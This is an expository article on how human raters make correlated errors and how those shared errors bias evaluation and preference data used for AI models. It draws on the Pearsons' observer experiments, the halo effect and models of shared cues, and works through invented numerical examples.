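# Correlated errors among human raters, and their effect on evaluation and preference data

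## Ratings, true scores and errors

Correlated errors among human raters are mistakes that several people make in the same direction on the same items. Suppose five people each score the same ten chatbot answers from 1 to 10. On nine of the answers, their scores scatter by a point or two around what a careful expert would give, some too high and some too low. The tenth answer is long, fluent and wrong. The expert, who has time to check the facts, would give it a 2, but the five raters, working separately, give it 6, 6, 7, 5 and 6. Their average of 6 is four points too high, yet it looks trustworthy because the five scores are so close together. A sixth rater from the same crowd would probably score it near 6 as well.

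The problem arises wherever people's judgments serve as measurements, from astronomers' timings to teachers' marks. It matters for AI because developers use human ratings to evaluate and train models. A rater may score a single answer on a scale, as above, or pick the better of two answers to one prompt (a preference pair). Raters also supply reference labels, which developers treat as the correct answers when they test a model. For training, developers can use the answers that people liked directly, or they can first train a reward model, a separate model that learns from preference pairs to score answers, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. If most raters share a mistake, averaging their scores or taking a majority vote does not remove it, so it can affect any of these uses.

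### True score, error, bias and variance

The true score of an item, θ, is the value the item would get from the standard that the rating is meant to follow. A rater's score x then splits in two:

x = θ + e

The error e is the rating minus the true score. The long answer has a true score θ of 2, so the rater who gave it a 7 made an error of +5. Borsboom (2005), in *True scores*, traces this equation to a paper Francis Ysidro Edgeworth read in Bath in 1888, in which he applied the theory of errors from physics and astronomy to the marking of student essays.

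The equation holds for any score and any true score, because e is just the difference between them. It becomes informative only with assumptions about e. *The Quality of Measurements and the Effects of Measurement Error* (Hanley, 2022) sets out the "classical" model for biostatistics students, in which errors average zero and are unrelated to the true value. The model also assumes that the errors in two independent measurements of the same thing are unrelated to each other, which is not true of the five raters' errors.

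Errors have a steady part and a scattered part. Mosteller and Elashoff, in *Errors*, an encyclopedia article from about 1966, separate the two by imagining that someone carries out the same investigation over and over. The average of all the results minus the true value is the bias. The spread of the results around their own average is the variance. The expected squared distance from the truth, or mean square error, is then the sum of two terms:

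mean square error = variance + bias²

Averaging over more repetitions shrinks the variance of the average towards zero but does not change the bias. If a thousand raters from the same crowd scored the long answer, their average would almost certainly be near 6, and the bias on that answer would still be about +4.

A bias is an average of errors, so the term is ambiguous unless it is clear whether the average is over items or over raters. A rater who scores everything a point too high has a bias over items, also called an offset. A long answer that raters score too high on average has a bias over raters. A panel can have either kind of bias without the other.

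### Two raters and five answers

Take two of the five raters, A and B, and five of the ten answers. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | True score θ | A's score | B's score | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 | −1 | +2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 (long, wrong) | 2 | 6 | 6 | +4 | +4 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | −2 | −1 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 | +1 |

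The error correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the last two columns. For each answer, take the distance of A's error from A's mean error, do the same for B, and multiply the two. The five products are −1, −1, 12, 2 and 4, which add up to 16. To put that on a scale from −1 to 1, divide by the square root of the two raters' summed squared distances multiplied together:

ρ = Σ(e_A − ē_A)(e_B − ē_B) / √[Σ(e_A − ē_A)² × Σ(e_B − ē_B)²] = 16 / √(26 × 16) ≈ 0.78

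So when A is too generous to an answer, B tends to be too generous to it as well. But most of this correlation comes from the long answer. Over the other four answers it falls to about 0.19, which shows how much a single item can affect a correlation over so few.

B's offset of one point doesn't affect ρ, because the calculation subtracts each rater's mean error. A low ρ therefore doesn't rule out every kind of shared error. If two raters both score items two points too high on average, and their remaining errors are unrelated, their error correlation is zero. The average of their ratings still includes the two-point offset on every item.

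The table also shows that an unbiased rater can be less accurate than a biased one. A's errors average zero with a variance of 5.2, so A's mean square error is 5.2. B is biased by 1, but B's errors have a variance of only 3.2, which gives a mean square error of 3.2 + 1² = 4.2.

A preference choice or label is either right or wrong, so its error has no size. Two raters' errors can still be correlated by coding each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0. ρ is then positive when both raters are wrong on the same items more often than expected by chance, given their separate error rates.

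### Three correlations that people confuse

The easiest correlation to compute is the one between two raters' scores. In the table it is 0.81, close to the error correlation of 0.78, but the closeness is an accident. Scores correlate mainly because the items really do differ. If two raters' errors are independent of each other and of the true scores, and equally large, their scores still correlate at

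var(θ) / [var(θ) + var(e)]

which can be close to 1. Hanley has a homely example. Four graduate students with clear plastic rulers measured the ears of eight people. In the first round of measurements the variance between the people was 26.00 square millimetres, the variance between the students was 1.11, and everything left over came to 0.97. The share that belongs to the people is 26.00 out of 28.08, or 0.93. Ears differ a lot and students with rulers differ a little, and that alone gives a high figure. It is no evidence that the students' errors were related. Nor is it evidence that they weren't: if all four had misread the same awkward ear by the same two millimetres, the calculation would have counted the two millimetres as part of the ear.

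A little algebra shows how the pieces mix. Substituting θ + e for each score gives

cov(x_A, x_B) = var(θ) + cov(θ, e_A) + cov(θ, e_B) + cov(e_A, e_B)

In the invented table, with sums instead of averages, this becomes 13 = 30 − 23 − 10 + 16. The two negative terms arise because A and B both tend to underrate the good answers relative to the poor ones. A shared scoring habit like this is one source of correlated errors. The scores alone are enough to calculate the 13, but splitting it into the four terms requires the true scores or some assumption in place of them.

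The correlation between two raters' errors on the same items is the last term, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Keeping raters apart is a common remedy, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors will be uncorrelated, a problem Karl Pearson studied in experiments with observers who worked independently.

One rater's errors can also be correlated across items. A rater may become harsher as they tire, or score an answer generously because the previous one was dreadful. An old example comes from C. S. Peirce, who in 1873 published the times that one observer took to respond to a sharp tone, with about 500 responses a day for 24 days. Mosteller and Elashoff reprint the daily averages from a 1929 reanalysis. After an unusual first day, the spread within each day implied that the day's average was accurate to about 1 or 2 milliseconds, so the averages for two days should seldom have differed by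 more than 3 to 6 milliseconds. The actual changes from one day to the next began −38, +2, −57 and +27 milliseconds, and the averages were still fluctuating after the twentieth day. Astronomers had tried to measure each observer's systematic error, their "personal equation", and subtract it, but their attempts kept failing, presumably because that error also changed from day to day.

Peirce's data are reaction times, but the same lesson about counting applies to ratings. Ten people who give 100 responses each have not produced 1,000 independent responses, and Mosteller and Elashoff call it a common error to calculate as if they had. Peirce's data come from one observer, and no amount of data from one person can show whether errors are correlated between people. Averaging in a second observer would have helped if he had drifted independently of the first, but much less if both had slowed down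 on the same days.

### Errors relative to what?

JCGM's *measurement error*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), defines error as the measured value minus a reference value, so the error depends on the reference used. The error is known if the reference is a calibration standard or an agreed conventional value, but it is unknown if the reference is a unique "true" value. For human ratings, the known case corresponds to gold items, whose correct rating comes from a source other than the raters being tested.

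Changing the reference changes the errors and can greatly change their correlation. Suppose the people who commissioned the ratings of the five answers decide that they wanted to measure how pleasant each answer was to read, not how accurate it was. Under that reference, the long answer's true score is 6, and we can assume the other true scores stay the same. A and B now have no error on the long answer, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, drops from 0.78 to 0.14. Their scores have not changed, so the correlation between those scores is still 0.81. Any reported error correlation therefore depends on a choice of reference, even if the report doesn't state it.

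Some definitions of the true score absorb the error that raters share. For the essays, Edgeworth proposed, in a passage Borsboom quotes, averaging the marks of competent critics, treating that average as the true judgment, and counting each critic's distance from it as his error. If the five raters count as the competent critics, the true score of the long answer is 6, their errors are 0, 0, +1, −1 and 0, and the mistake they all made is part of the true score. With only two raters, the errors measured from their average are always equal and opposite, so ρ is −1 whenever the gap between the raters varies. Similar definitions are routine in testing. The company behind the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, told candidates in a leaflet that Hanley reproduces that their true score was their average over every edition of the test that could ever be constructed. Under that definition,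 a flaw common to all possible editions would be part of the true score.

Defining θ by an outside standard avoids this, but only if there is one. Mosteller and Elashoff call the idea of a true value "most touchy", because it assumes that someone could describe an ideal investigation for measuring it. That is harder when the question is broad, as in their example of American opinion before the country entered the Second World War. Within about six weeks, variations on a question about aiding Britain even at the risk of war drew approval from 76, 73, 58, 78, 74 and 56 per cent of respondents. Around the same time, questions about entering the war immediately drew 22, 17 and 8 per cent. It is hard to believe that all these figures reflect one true number for "interventionist attitude". A true percentage who would say yes to one particular question is more plausible, though even then the interviewer's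 opinions and social class may affect the replies.

Researchers disagree over how far the doubt extends. Willink observes in *Measurement Uncertainty and Probability* that people concerned with statistical inference seem to assume a true value exists, while measurement scientists don't. Some of the disagreement may be verbal, since different schools use terms such as "true value" and "error" for different concepts, according to Ehrlich in *Evolution of Philosophy and Description of Measurement*. But not all of it is verbal, since Teller argues in *Measurement Accuracy Realism* that we shouldn't suppose even the temperature of a glass of water is some definite number.

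In practice, the length of a line is still one of the easiest cases. Two people who disagree about it can use a better ruler. If the ruler has expanded with heat, they can correct the reading with an equation for thermal expansion, an example used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. Even if Teller's objection is right, it would hardly matter to someone checking estimates to the nearest millimetre.

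It is much less clear that the helpfulness of an answer has a true score. A beginner may want three paragraphs where an expert wants one line, and there is no more accurate measure to settle the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt that some concepts, such as poverty and the quality of PhD programmes, have too many sides to fit on a single scale without losing meaning. Helpfulness seems to be another such concept. If raters A and B both prefer a warm tone and the scoring guide doesn't mention tone, it isn't clear that their shared preference is an error.

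One response is to give up on true values and judge accuracy by how well different measurements agree. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a shared bias can keep individual errors from cancelling out in the average. Philosophers who judge accuracy by agreement therefore look for results that hold up across different measurement processes. Five raters who all favor long answers are closer to one process repeated five times than to five different ones.

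Mosteller and Elashoff take a more workable approach, keeping the true value as a useful idea because some methods come much nearer to the ideal than others and the better ones can stand in for it. The US Census Bureau, for instance, checked its census against a more careful survey and found that the census understated the share of people in the labour force. Some ratings of chatbot answers can be checked in the same way. An expert can look up whether the long answer gets its facts right, which provides a standard for judging a claim that five raters overrated its accuracy. Anyone claiming that they overrated its helpfulness would first have to define what would have counted as helpful, and to whom.

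## Pearson's experiments on observers who worked independently

A nineteenth-century astronomer timed a star crossing a wire in the telescope by listening to a clock tick off the seconds and judging by eye how far between two ticks the crossing fell. Two careful observers could get consistently different times. According to Merz (1906), hardly anyone at the start of the century recognised that this was normal. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, dismissed an assistant whose observations differed from his own by a constant amount.

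The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel then discovered that pairs of observers regularly differed in this way, and astronomers came to call these differences the "personal equation". It is the offset described in the previous section. An observer's absolute personal equation is their average error, measured from the true time. The relative personal equation is the gap between two observers' averages. If A records crossings 0.3 seconds late on average and B records them 0.5 seconds late, those are their absolute personal equations, and the relative one is 0.2 seconds.

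The relative version is much easier to get, because A and B can compare their times without anyone knowing the correct time. But if something about the viewing conditions delays them both by another 0.1 seconds, the gap between them is still 0.2 seconds, because subtracting one time from the other cancels the error they share.

According to Egon Pearson's *On the Variations in Personal Equation and the Correlation of Successive Judgments* (1922), astronomers usually averaged an observer's personal equation over a year and used the average to correct that year's observations. Textbooks said that the personal equation stayed about the same for "short periods" if the observer was in normal health, but they didn't define a short period. Astronomers attributed the remaining variation to accident and assumed that it was random and followed a Gaussian curve. If the remaining errors are accidental,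 one observer's should be unrelated to another's.

In *On Errors of Observation* (1893), the psychologist James McKeen Cattell had already argued that constant errors lie entirely outside the method of least squares, the standard technique for combining observations, and that in the astronomers' case they were far more serious than variable errors. But he thought that more observations could make one observer's variable error as small as desired.

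Peirce's reaction times did not fit that view well, because their average shifted from day to day and the scatter within each day was not Gaussian. On all 24 days in the table that Mosteller and Elashoff reprint, the middle half of the responses covered a narrower range than it would in a Gaussian curve with the same standard deviation, and on the most extreme day the range was about half as wide. But comparing the scatter of different observers required testing several people at once.

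### Three observers at the same time

In 1902 the statistician Karl Pearson published *On the Mathematical Theory of Errors of Judgment* in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*. It describes several series of experiments that three observers carried out simultaneously under identical conditions. This account relies on a summary by his son Egon, who reported "a marked correlation" between the variations in the observers' absolute personal equations. When one observer's error was above his or her own average, the others' errors tended to be above theirs.

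The summary describes the size of the correlation only as "marked". It includes no description of the tasks, number of trials or explanation for the correlation. It is therefore decent evidence that observers who appear independent can have correlated errors, but it doesn't provide a reusable value of ρ.

The observers' offsets can't explain the result, since offsets don't affect a correlation. An astronomer who knew every observer's personal equation exactly and subtracted it would still have had correlated errors. The average of three corrected observers would then have been less precise than the usual formula implied. Comparing the observers wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because correlated errors keep their results close together.

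The correlation refutes the idea that each observer's scatter comes entirely from accidents that affect him alone. Egon Pearson thought it was also enough, by itself, to show that one observer's judgments were not randomly distributed about his mean personal equation. It isn't enough if "randomly" means without a pattern over time. Suppose a distraction in the room pushes all three observers the same way on each trial, by an amount that varies unpredictably from one trial to the next. Their errors will be correlated, but each observer's results, taken alone, will show no pattern. Detecting a pattern over time takes a different kind of test.

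The correlation might have arisen because something in the room disturbed all three observers at once, or because some trials were more misleading than others. The observers could also have tired, or improved with practice, on the same schedule, or they could have shared a way of using the scale, such as overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. Egon Pearson doesn't favor any of these explanations in his summary. Identical conditions make the observers' errors comparable, but they also ensure that any disturbance affects everyone together, which makes it hard to tell a disturbance from a shared habit. Having the observers judge the same things on different days, or in different orders, would help to separate the two.

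The Royal Society's two referees both recommended publication in full, though not with equal enthusiasm, according to the summaries of their reports in the Society's catalogue. In *Referee's report by Herbert Hall Turner* (1901), Turner called the main point "distinctly new" and said it would need strong insistence to overcome the apparently mistaken traditions of the usual theory of errors. He found the numerical analysis convincing, and his main complaint was that the paper had a little too much "talky-talk". He thought the points had gone unrecognised for so long because they were not obvious from diagrams.

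The other referee was less comfortable with the mathematics. In *Referee's report by William Napier Shaw* (1901), Shaw admitted that he was quite unfamiliar with the mathematical literature and was the kind of critic Pearson had tried to ward off for not clearly understanding random sampling. Checking the mathematics would have taken him well past his deadline, so he accepted it and commented as a reader. He thought the paper was inflated and would have been better at half the length. He also found it incomplete, because its last part relied on proofs in Pearson's unpublished papers. His recommendation is therefore no evidence that the analysis was right, whereas Turner at least said that the numbers had persuaded him.

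### One observer over time

Twenty years later, Egon Pearson studied how one person's judgment varies from one attempt to the next, a question his father's result had raised but not settled. He was the observer in the first four of his five experiments.

In the first experiment, he marked off what looked like a third of a printed line 7.53 inches long. In the second, he marked what looked like the middle of a 5.94-inch line. He made a quick pencil stroke, turned the form face down and took a new one, completing about one every five seconds. He discarded the first seven lines of each sitting, which were for practice, and kept the next 63. He then measured the position of each mark with a ruler to about a hundredth of an inch.

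The next two experiments tested how well he could judge ten seconds. He tapped a key at the beginning and end of each interval, and an instrument recorded the taps on a paper tape alongside the swings of a pendulum. In one experiment he counted under his breath, saying "sen" instead of "seven" to keep the counts even. In the other he didn't count, which was much harder. He found himself picturing the second hand of a watch, which at times seemed to stop or move backwards, and a few of his intervals were closer to twenty seconds.

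Each of these four experiments had 1,260 judgments, in 20 series of 63. The fifth had only nine series of 51 readings, taken from photographs of the spectrum of a new star. For each reading, the measurer slid the plate until some feature of the spectrum lined up with a wire in the eyepiece. Egon Pearson thought there were too few of these readings to carry much weight.

He split every judgment y into three parts:

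y = slow change + change within the session + residual

The slow change, which he called "secular", carries on from one sitting to the next, even across a break of several days. The change within a session starts again each time, and fatigue is an obvious possible cause. The residual is whatever remains. In the trisection experiment, his estimates of a third clearly tended to shrink both over the 20 series and within each one. The size of the scatter could also change. In the experiment on ten seconds without counting, his later judgments were more erratic than his earlier ones.

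To see whether one judgment was related to the next, Pearson correlated judgments 1 to 50 of a series with judgments 2 to 51. He then correlated judgments 1 to 50 with 3 to 52 for a gap of two, and so on up to a gap of 13, always with 50 pairs. Pooling the 20 series gave him 1,000 pairs for each gap.

Pooling brings in the slow change, and an invented example shows how much difference that can make. Suppose that the averages of the series vary with a standard deviation of 3, and that the judgments within each series scatter around its average with a standard deviation of 4, with no relation between one judgment and the next. The pooled correlation will be about

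3² / (3² + 4²) = 0.36

and it will be the same whether the judgments are one apart or thirteen apart. Two judgments from one sitting resemble each other simply because they come from the same sitting.

To correct for this, he calculated the correlation on the raw judgments, again after subtracting the average of each series, and a third time after also removing the trend within each series. A considerable part of the correlation between successive judgments came from the slow change. In the trisections, the change within sessions also contributed.

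Pearson didn't assume that the residuals were random either. He divided each one further, into the estimate the observer meant to record and accidental errors in recording it, such as a slip of the pencil. Unrelated recording errors would partly hide a correlation between the intended estimates.

Correlation between successive judgments affects how far their average can be trusted. Under the standard formula, the average of ten judgments has a tenth of the variance of a single judgment. Egon Pearson pointed out that in one of the series of 63 judgments he plotted, many runs of ten successive judgments had averages much further from the overall average than the formula would predict. As a made-up example, suppose each judgment correlates at 0.5 with the next, 0.25 with the one after, and so on, halving each time. The variance of the average of ten is then about 2.6 times the value from the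 formula, so the ten judgments are worth slightly fewer than four independent ones.

Pearson acknowledged that experimenting on himself could bias the results. He said that an observer who didn't know the purpose would have been better but wasn't practicable. He thought prejudice was unlikely to have affected the results, because he hadn't finished analysing any experiment or developed the general theory until all the experiments were over. In the experiments with lines, though, he sometimes measured a series right after marking it. If he remembered that his marks had been much too far to one side, he would almost certainly have adjusted in the next series. He thought this would have disturbed the slow change across series but barely affected the correlation within a series. In the timing experiments, he avoided the problem by measuring the tapes only after both experiments were finished.

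### Telling the two kinds of dependence apart

Karl Pearson studied the correlation between different people's errors in the same trials, while Egon Pearson studied the correlation between one person's successive judgments. Either can occur without the other. If two raters drift for unrelated reasons, each rater's errors are correlated over time but not with the other's. If the same unpredictable distractions affect both raters, their errors are correlated with each other but not with their own earlier errors.

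They can also get mixed up. Suppose that two raters score six answers in the same order, with these invented errors:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's error | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B's error | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The error correlation is 0.80, but both raters become more generous as they go along. The changes from each answer to the next are +2, −1, +2, −1 and +2 for A, and +2, +1, +1, +1 and 0 for B, and the correlation between these changes is zero. In this example the whole correlation comes from the upward drift, and there is no sign that any particular answer misled both raters.

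This is a simple case of a method that Egon Pearson took from "Student", the pen name of the statistician William Gosset. If each series of errors is a straight-line trend plus a residual, taking differences between successive errors turns the trend into a constant, which does not affect the correlation. Curved trends need repeated differencing. The method recovers the correlation between the residuals if they are random in time.

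Egon Pearson's own subject was the case in which they are not, and he worked out a more general formula. For first differences, it comes to

r = (2ρ₀ − ρ₁ − ρ₋₁) / (2√[(1 − a)(1 − b)])

Here ρ₀ is the correlation between the two raters' residuals on the same answer. ρ₁ and ρ₋₁ are the correlations between one rater's residual on an answer and the other's residual on the next or previous answer, respectively, and a and b are the correlations between each rater's own successive residuals. If the other four correlations are zero, r equals ρ₀ and Student's method works. But if a and b are both 0.3, and ρ₁ and ρ₋₁ are zero, the method gives 0.57 when the true correlation is 0.4.

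Drift is still a harmful kind of shared error. In the table, A and B overrate the last answer by 4 and 5 points, so their average is 4.5 points too high. The cause of a shared error matters because the remedies differ. Shorter sessions might help if raters drift because they are tired, but they wouldn't help with an answer that fools alert raters.

Drift also weakens the evidence for a correlation between people. Two raters who drift for unrelated reasons may happen to drift in the same direction, which can produce a high correlation over a single session. Hundreds of trials from that session don't help much, because they all reflect the same two drifts. Repeating the experiment over many sessions is a better check, since unrelated drifts shouldn't keep going in the same direction.

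### From lines and clocks to text

Karl Pearson found that his observers' errors were correlated even after allowing for each person's average. The errors were measured from a known standard, so they were mistakes rather than differences in taste. His result is a good reason to doubt that raters' errors are independent just because the raters worked separately and each had their usual harshness corrected.

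I don't think the experiments offer much guidance on how large the correlation would be for text, or even on whether it would be larger or smaller than for his observers.

Text raters may share assumptions, such as that a long answer is a careful one, that have no equivalent when people judge a length or a time. They may also disagree so much about everything else that their shared error is small by comparison.

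Egon Pearson's experiments are even further from this case in one respect. In the first two, he judged the same line 1,260 times, so no item could be more misleading than another. Any variation came from him or his surroundings. His results are relevant to a rater whose standard slowly changes while working through 63 answers in a sitting, but not to a long, wrong answer that five fresh raters all overrate. He had asked two Cambridge colleagues, E. A. Milne and L. J. Comrie, to try further experiments on estimating length, but left those results for a future paper.

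Both Pearsons also had a way to measure errors; Egon, for example, could check judgments with a ruler. A project that rates text needs gold items for this, and several raters must score the same gold items to repeat Karl Pearson's test. If the gold items were spread through a session, the project could also repeat Egon's test by comparing each rater's errors on early items with their errors on later ones.

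The order of the items matters too. If every rater sees the answers in the same order, fatigue will affect everyone's score for the last answer, and the answer itself will seem misleading. If each rater sees a different order, fatigue affects different answers for different raters and partly averages out. Varying the order does not remove errors caused by the answer itself, such as when its length misleads raters.

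## How shared scoring habits make errors correlate

Two raters who never meet can still make similar errors, either because they use the scale in the same way or because the same feature of an answer misleads them both. A simple model keeps these causes apart by splitting one rater's error on one item into four parts:

e = a + g(θ − μ) + s + u

Here θ is the item's true score and μ is the average true score across items. The offset, a, is the same on every item. The scale slope error, g, is the rater's tendency to stretch scores away from the average (if g is positive) or compress them towards it (if g is negative). The shared item error, s, varies from item to item but is the same for every rater. The private noise, u, is the remaining error, such as from a slip or a passing mood.

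Adding the true score to both sides gives the rating itself:

x = μ + a + (1 + g)(θ − μ) + s + u

A rater with g = −0.3 therefore records 70% of an item's distance from the average. If the average is 5 and we ignore the other parts of the error, this rater gives 7.1 to an answer worth 8 and 2.9 to an answer worth 2. A rater with g = +0.3 gives the same two answers 8.9 and 1.1.

### From habits to a correlation

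The covariance of two raters' errors is the average of the products used earlier to calculate ρ. Subtracting each rater's mean error leaves three parts that vary across items (slope, shared item error and noise), so each product has nine terms. Seven of the nine average zero if the true scores, the shared item errors and the two raters' noise are all uncorrelated with one another. That leaves

cov(e₁, e₂) = g₁g₂ var(θ) + var(s)

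Fixed offsets add nothing to the covariance between two raters' errors. Shared item errors can only raise it, because they contribute a variance, which can't be negative. The slope term can raise or lower it. Raters who compress the scale underrate good answers and overrate poor ones, while raters who stretch it do the reverse, so two raters' errors go in the same direction if they share the habit and in opposite directions if one compresses and the other stretches.

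The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two error variances, each of which is g² var(θ) + var(s) + var(u). Suppose the true scores have variance 1, the noise has variance 0.25, and there is no shared item error.

| Rater 1's g | Rater 2's g | Covariance of errors | Error correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.34 ≈ 0.26 |
| +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.34 ≈ 0.26 |
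| −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.09 | −0.09 / 0.34 ≈ −0.26 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The error correlation is the same whether both raters compress or both stretch, although their scores would agree more closely if both stretched.

Raters with no slope errors would also have a ρ of 0.26 if the shared item errors had a variance of 0.09, but the harm would be different. If every rater on a large panel has g = −0.3, the panel's average scores are too close together but still in the right order. That matters to a developer who wants to know whether an answer deserves at least an 8, but hardly matters to one who only wants to know which of two answers is better. Shared item errors can put the answers in the wrong order, no matter how many raters there are.

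The formula's assumptions can fail, for example when shared item errors are correlated with true scores. In the five-answer table near the start, the long, wrong answer had the lowest true score, so overrating it looks like compressing the scale. A straight line fitted to B's errors has a slope of −0.33 over all five answers but +0.07 without the long one, so that one answer made B seem to share A's habit of compression. A's slope is −0.77 with the long answer and −0.43 without it, so A does seem to compress. This kind of correlation adds another term, (g₁ + g₂)cov(θ, s), to the covariance.

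Raters' noise may also be less independent than the model assumes. Two raters who trained together may share a mistake that the rest of the panel doesn't make. Because s is common to every rater, this mistake falls in the two raters' u terms instead, which makes those terms correlated and adds cov(u₁, u₂) to the raters' covariance.

### Central tendency and extreme scoring

Researchers who study exam marking call slope error with a negative g central tendency, or centrality, and slope error with a positive g extreme response style. *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2021) describes the first as scores clustering around the midpoint of the scale and the second as scores shifting towards its ends.

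The match isn't exact, because raters may compress their scores towards the midpoint of the scale, which may not be the average true score of the items. For example, if most of the answers are good and their average true score is 7.5 on a scale whose midpoint is 5.5, a rater with g = −0.3 who compresses towards 5.5 will score the answers 0.6 points too low on average, so the habit produces an offset as well as a slope error.

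One way to detect central tendency is to fit a statistical model to all the ratings, then subtract the score it predicts for each rater on each essay from the score the rater gave. A rater who stays near the middle will score below the prediction on strong essays and above it on weak ones, so the differences will be negatively correlated with the predictions. Eckes and Jin cite a simulation in which this correlation performed best of the indices compared, with very few false alarms or misses.

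Their own model estimates central tendency directly by giving each rater a severity, which acts like an offset, and a separate centrality weight. Its thresholds are the points at which a piece of writing is equally likely to get one score or the next one up. A large weight spreads the thresholds apart, so the middle scores cover a wider range of quality, while a small weight brings them together and makes extreme scores more common.

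Eckes and Jin applied the model to two sets of scores from writing tests for admission to higher education in Germany. Raters differed in centrality as well as in severity. These tendencies were only moderately correlated in one set and uncorrelated in the other, so a rater's severity does little to predict whether the rater avoids extreme scores. The differences in centrality also changed the rank order of the examinees.

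These methods compare raters with one another. If every rater compressed the scale to the same degree, the estimated thresholds would account for the compression, and no rater would look unusual. The German results are therefore evidence that slope errors vary between raters, but they don't measure the average slope error, which is the part raters share.

Raters are likely to share some tendency to score towards the middle. On a scale from 1 to 5, no one can overrate an answer that deserves a 5 or underrate one that deserves a 1, so every error on those answers is towards the middle. Unsure raters may also choose a 3 because it seems safe. Other tasks may have the opposite effect. People's probability estimates, for example, are generally too extreme, though there are clear exceptions.

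### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described a different habit, which he called a "halo" (Thorndike, 1920). Raters tended to think of a person as rather good or rather inferior in general, and this influenced their ratings of the person's separate qualities. Thorndike found the habit in the US Army's ratings of its officers, even though superiors were emphatically instructed to rate physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character independently of one another. *Procedures in employment psychology* gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.58 with ratings of leadership, 0.51 with ratings of physique and 0.64 with ratings of character.

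Those correlations come from a single judge, so they can't show that different raters make the same errors. They don't prove that the judge made any errors either, because people with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average, as Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect*. Nisbett and Wilson also imagine a football player and a drama major who each think the men they like are handsome, but who like different men. Both raters' scores would show a correlation between likability and looks, though the two wouldn't agree about anyone. If halos work like that, with each rater forming a private impression, they belong in u.

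Nisbett and Wilson's experiment showed that many raters can also share the same halo. The researchers filmed two interviews with the same instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. He was warm and respectful towards students in one interview, and cold and distrustful in the other. Each of 118 American students watched one of the interviews in a group, without discussing it, then rated how much they liked him and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

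On an eight-point scale, students' average liking for the instructor was 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. A substantial majority of those who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while a substantial majority of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. Those who saw the warm version also rated his mannerisms and accent more favorably. To check whether he had simply smiled more in the warm version, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions.

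In the model, the two interviews are two items. The silent ratings suggest that his appearance deserved about the same score in both, but his manner of speaking changed the average rating a lot, which is a difference in s. The experiment doesn't give a value for ρ because each student saw only one version of the interview. Students still disagreed despite the halo, and about half of those who saw the warm version found his accent irritating.

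The students didn't seem to notice the effect. When asked whether liking him had influenced their other ratings, most said it hadn't. Many who saw the cold version thought the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. People can't easily correct for an influence they don't notice, which may be why emphatic instructions didn't get rid of the halo in the army ratings.

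In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The raters rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. Neither fault depends on the prompt, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters formed a poor first impression and then expected to find other faults. A confident tone, by contrast, made factual errors harder to spot.

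### Shared training and shared cues

Raters can also form the same mistaken impression by reasoning sensibly from the same evidence. Different experts' judgments are often highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. The usual explanation was that experts have similar training and see the same data, and Broomell and Budescu wanted to know how much each matters.

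They assumed that each expert's judgment is a weighted average of cues, plus noise. A cue is any piece of information the expert uses, such as a medical test or, for an essay rater, the range of the vocabulary. If two experts are equally noisy and equally selective about cues, the correlation between their judgments is

r = [c + (1 − c)((k − 1)wv + 1/k)] / {[c + (1 − c)((k − 1)v + 1/k)] × (1 + δ)}

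Here k is the number of cues and c is the correlation between them. The variance of each expert's weights, v, measures how unevenly the expert weights the cues, and w is the correlation between the two experts' weights. δ is the noise relative to the variance of the judgment without noise. As c approaches 1, the weights drop out of the formula and r approaches 1/(1 + δ).

Suppose one rater judges essays only by length and another only by vocabulary, and length and vocabulary correlate at 0.6. Without noise, their scores also correlate at 0.6, even though the raters judge different features. If each rater instead averages five cues that the other ignores, and all ten cues correlate with one another at 0.6, their scores correlate at about 0.88.

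Over most of the range that Broomell and Budescu examined, the correlation between experts' judgments depended more on how correlated the cues were than on how similarly the experts weighted them, and this difference grew with the number of cues. In a simulation with eight cues, giving experts quite different weights didn't change the correlation between their judgments much. This suggests that training affects the correlation more by teaching raters which evidence to look at than by teaching them to weigh it alike.

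Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts who played in fantasy leagues. Each expert estimated the value of unnamed players from four or five statistics. To measure the noise, they had the experts judge some of the same players again a few days later.

| Group | Number of cues | Correlation between cues | Predicted correlation between experts | Observed correlation |
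|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The model put the groups in the right order, and its predictions were fairly close. But there were only 25 pairs of experts, and the weights and noise in the formula came from the same people whose correlations it was predicting. The correlation between cues is also clearly not the only factor, since group 2 had less correlated cues than group 1 but more correlated experts.

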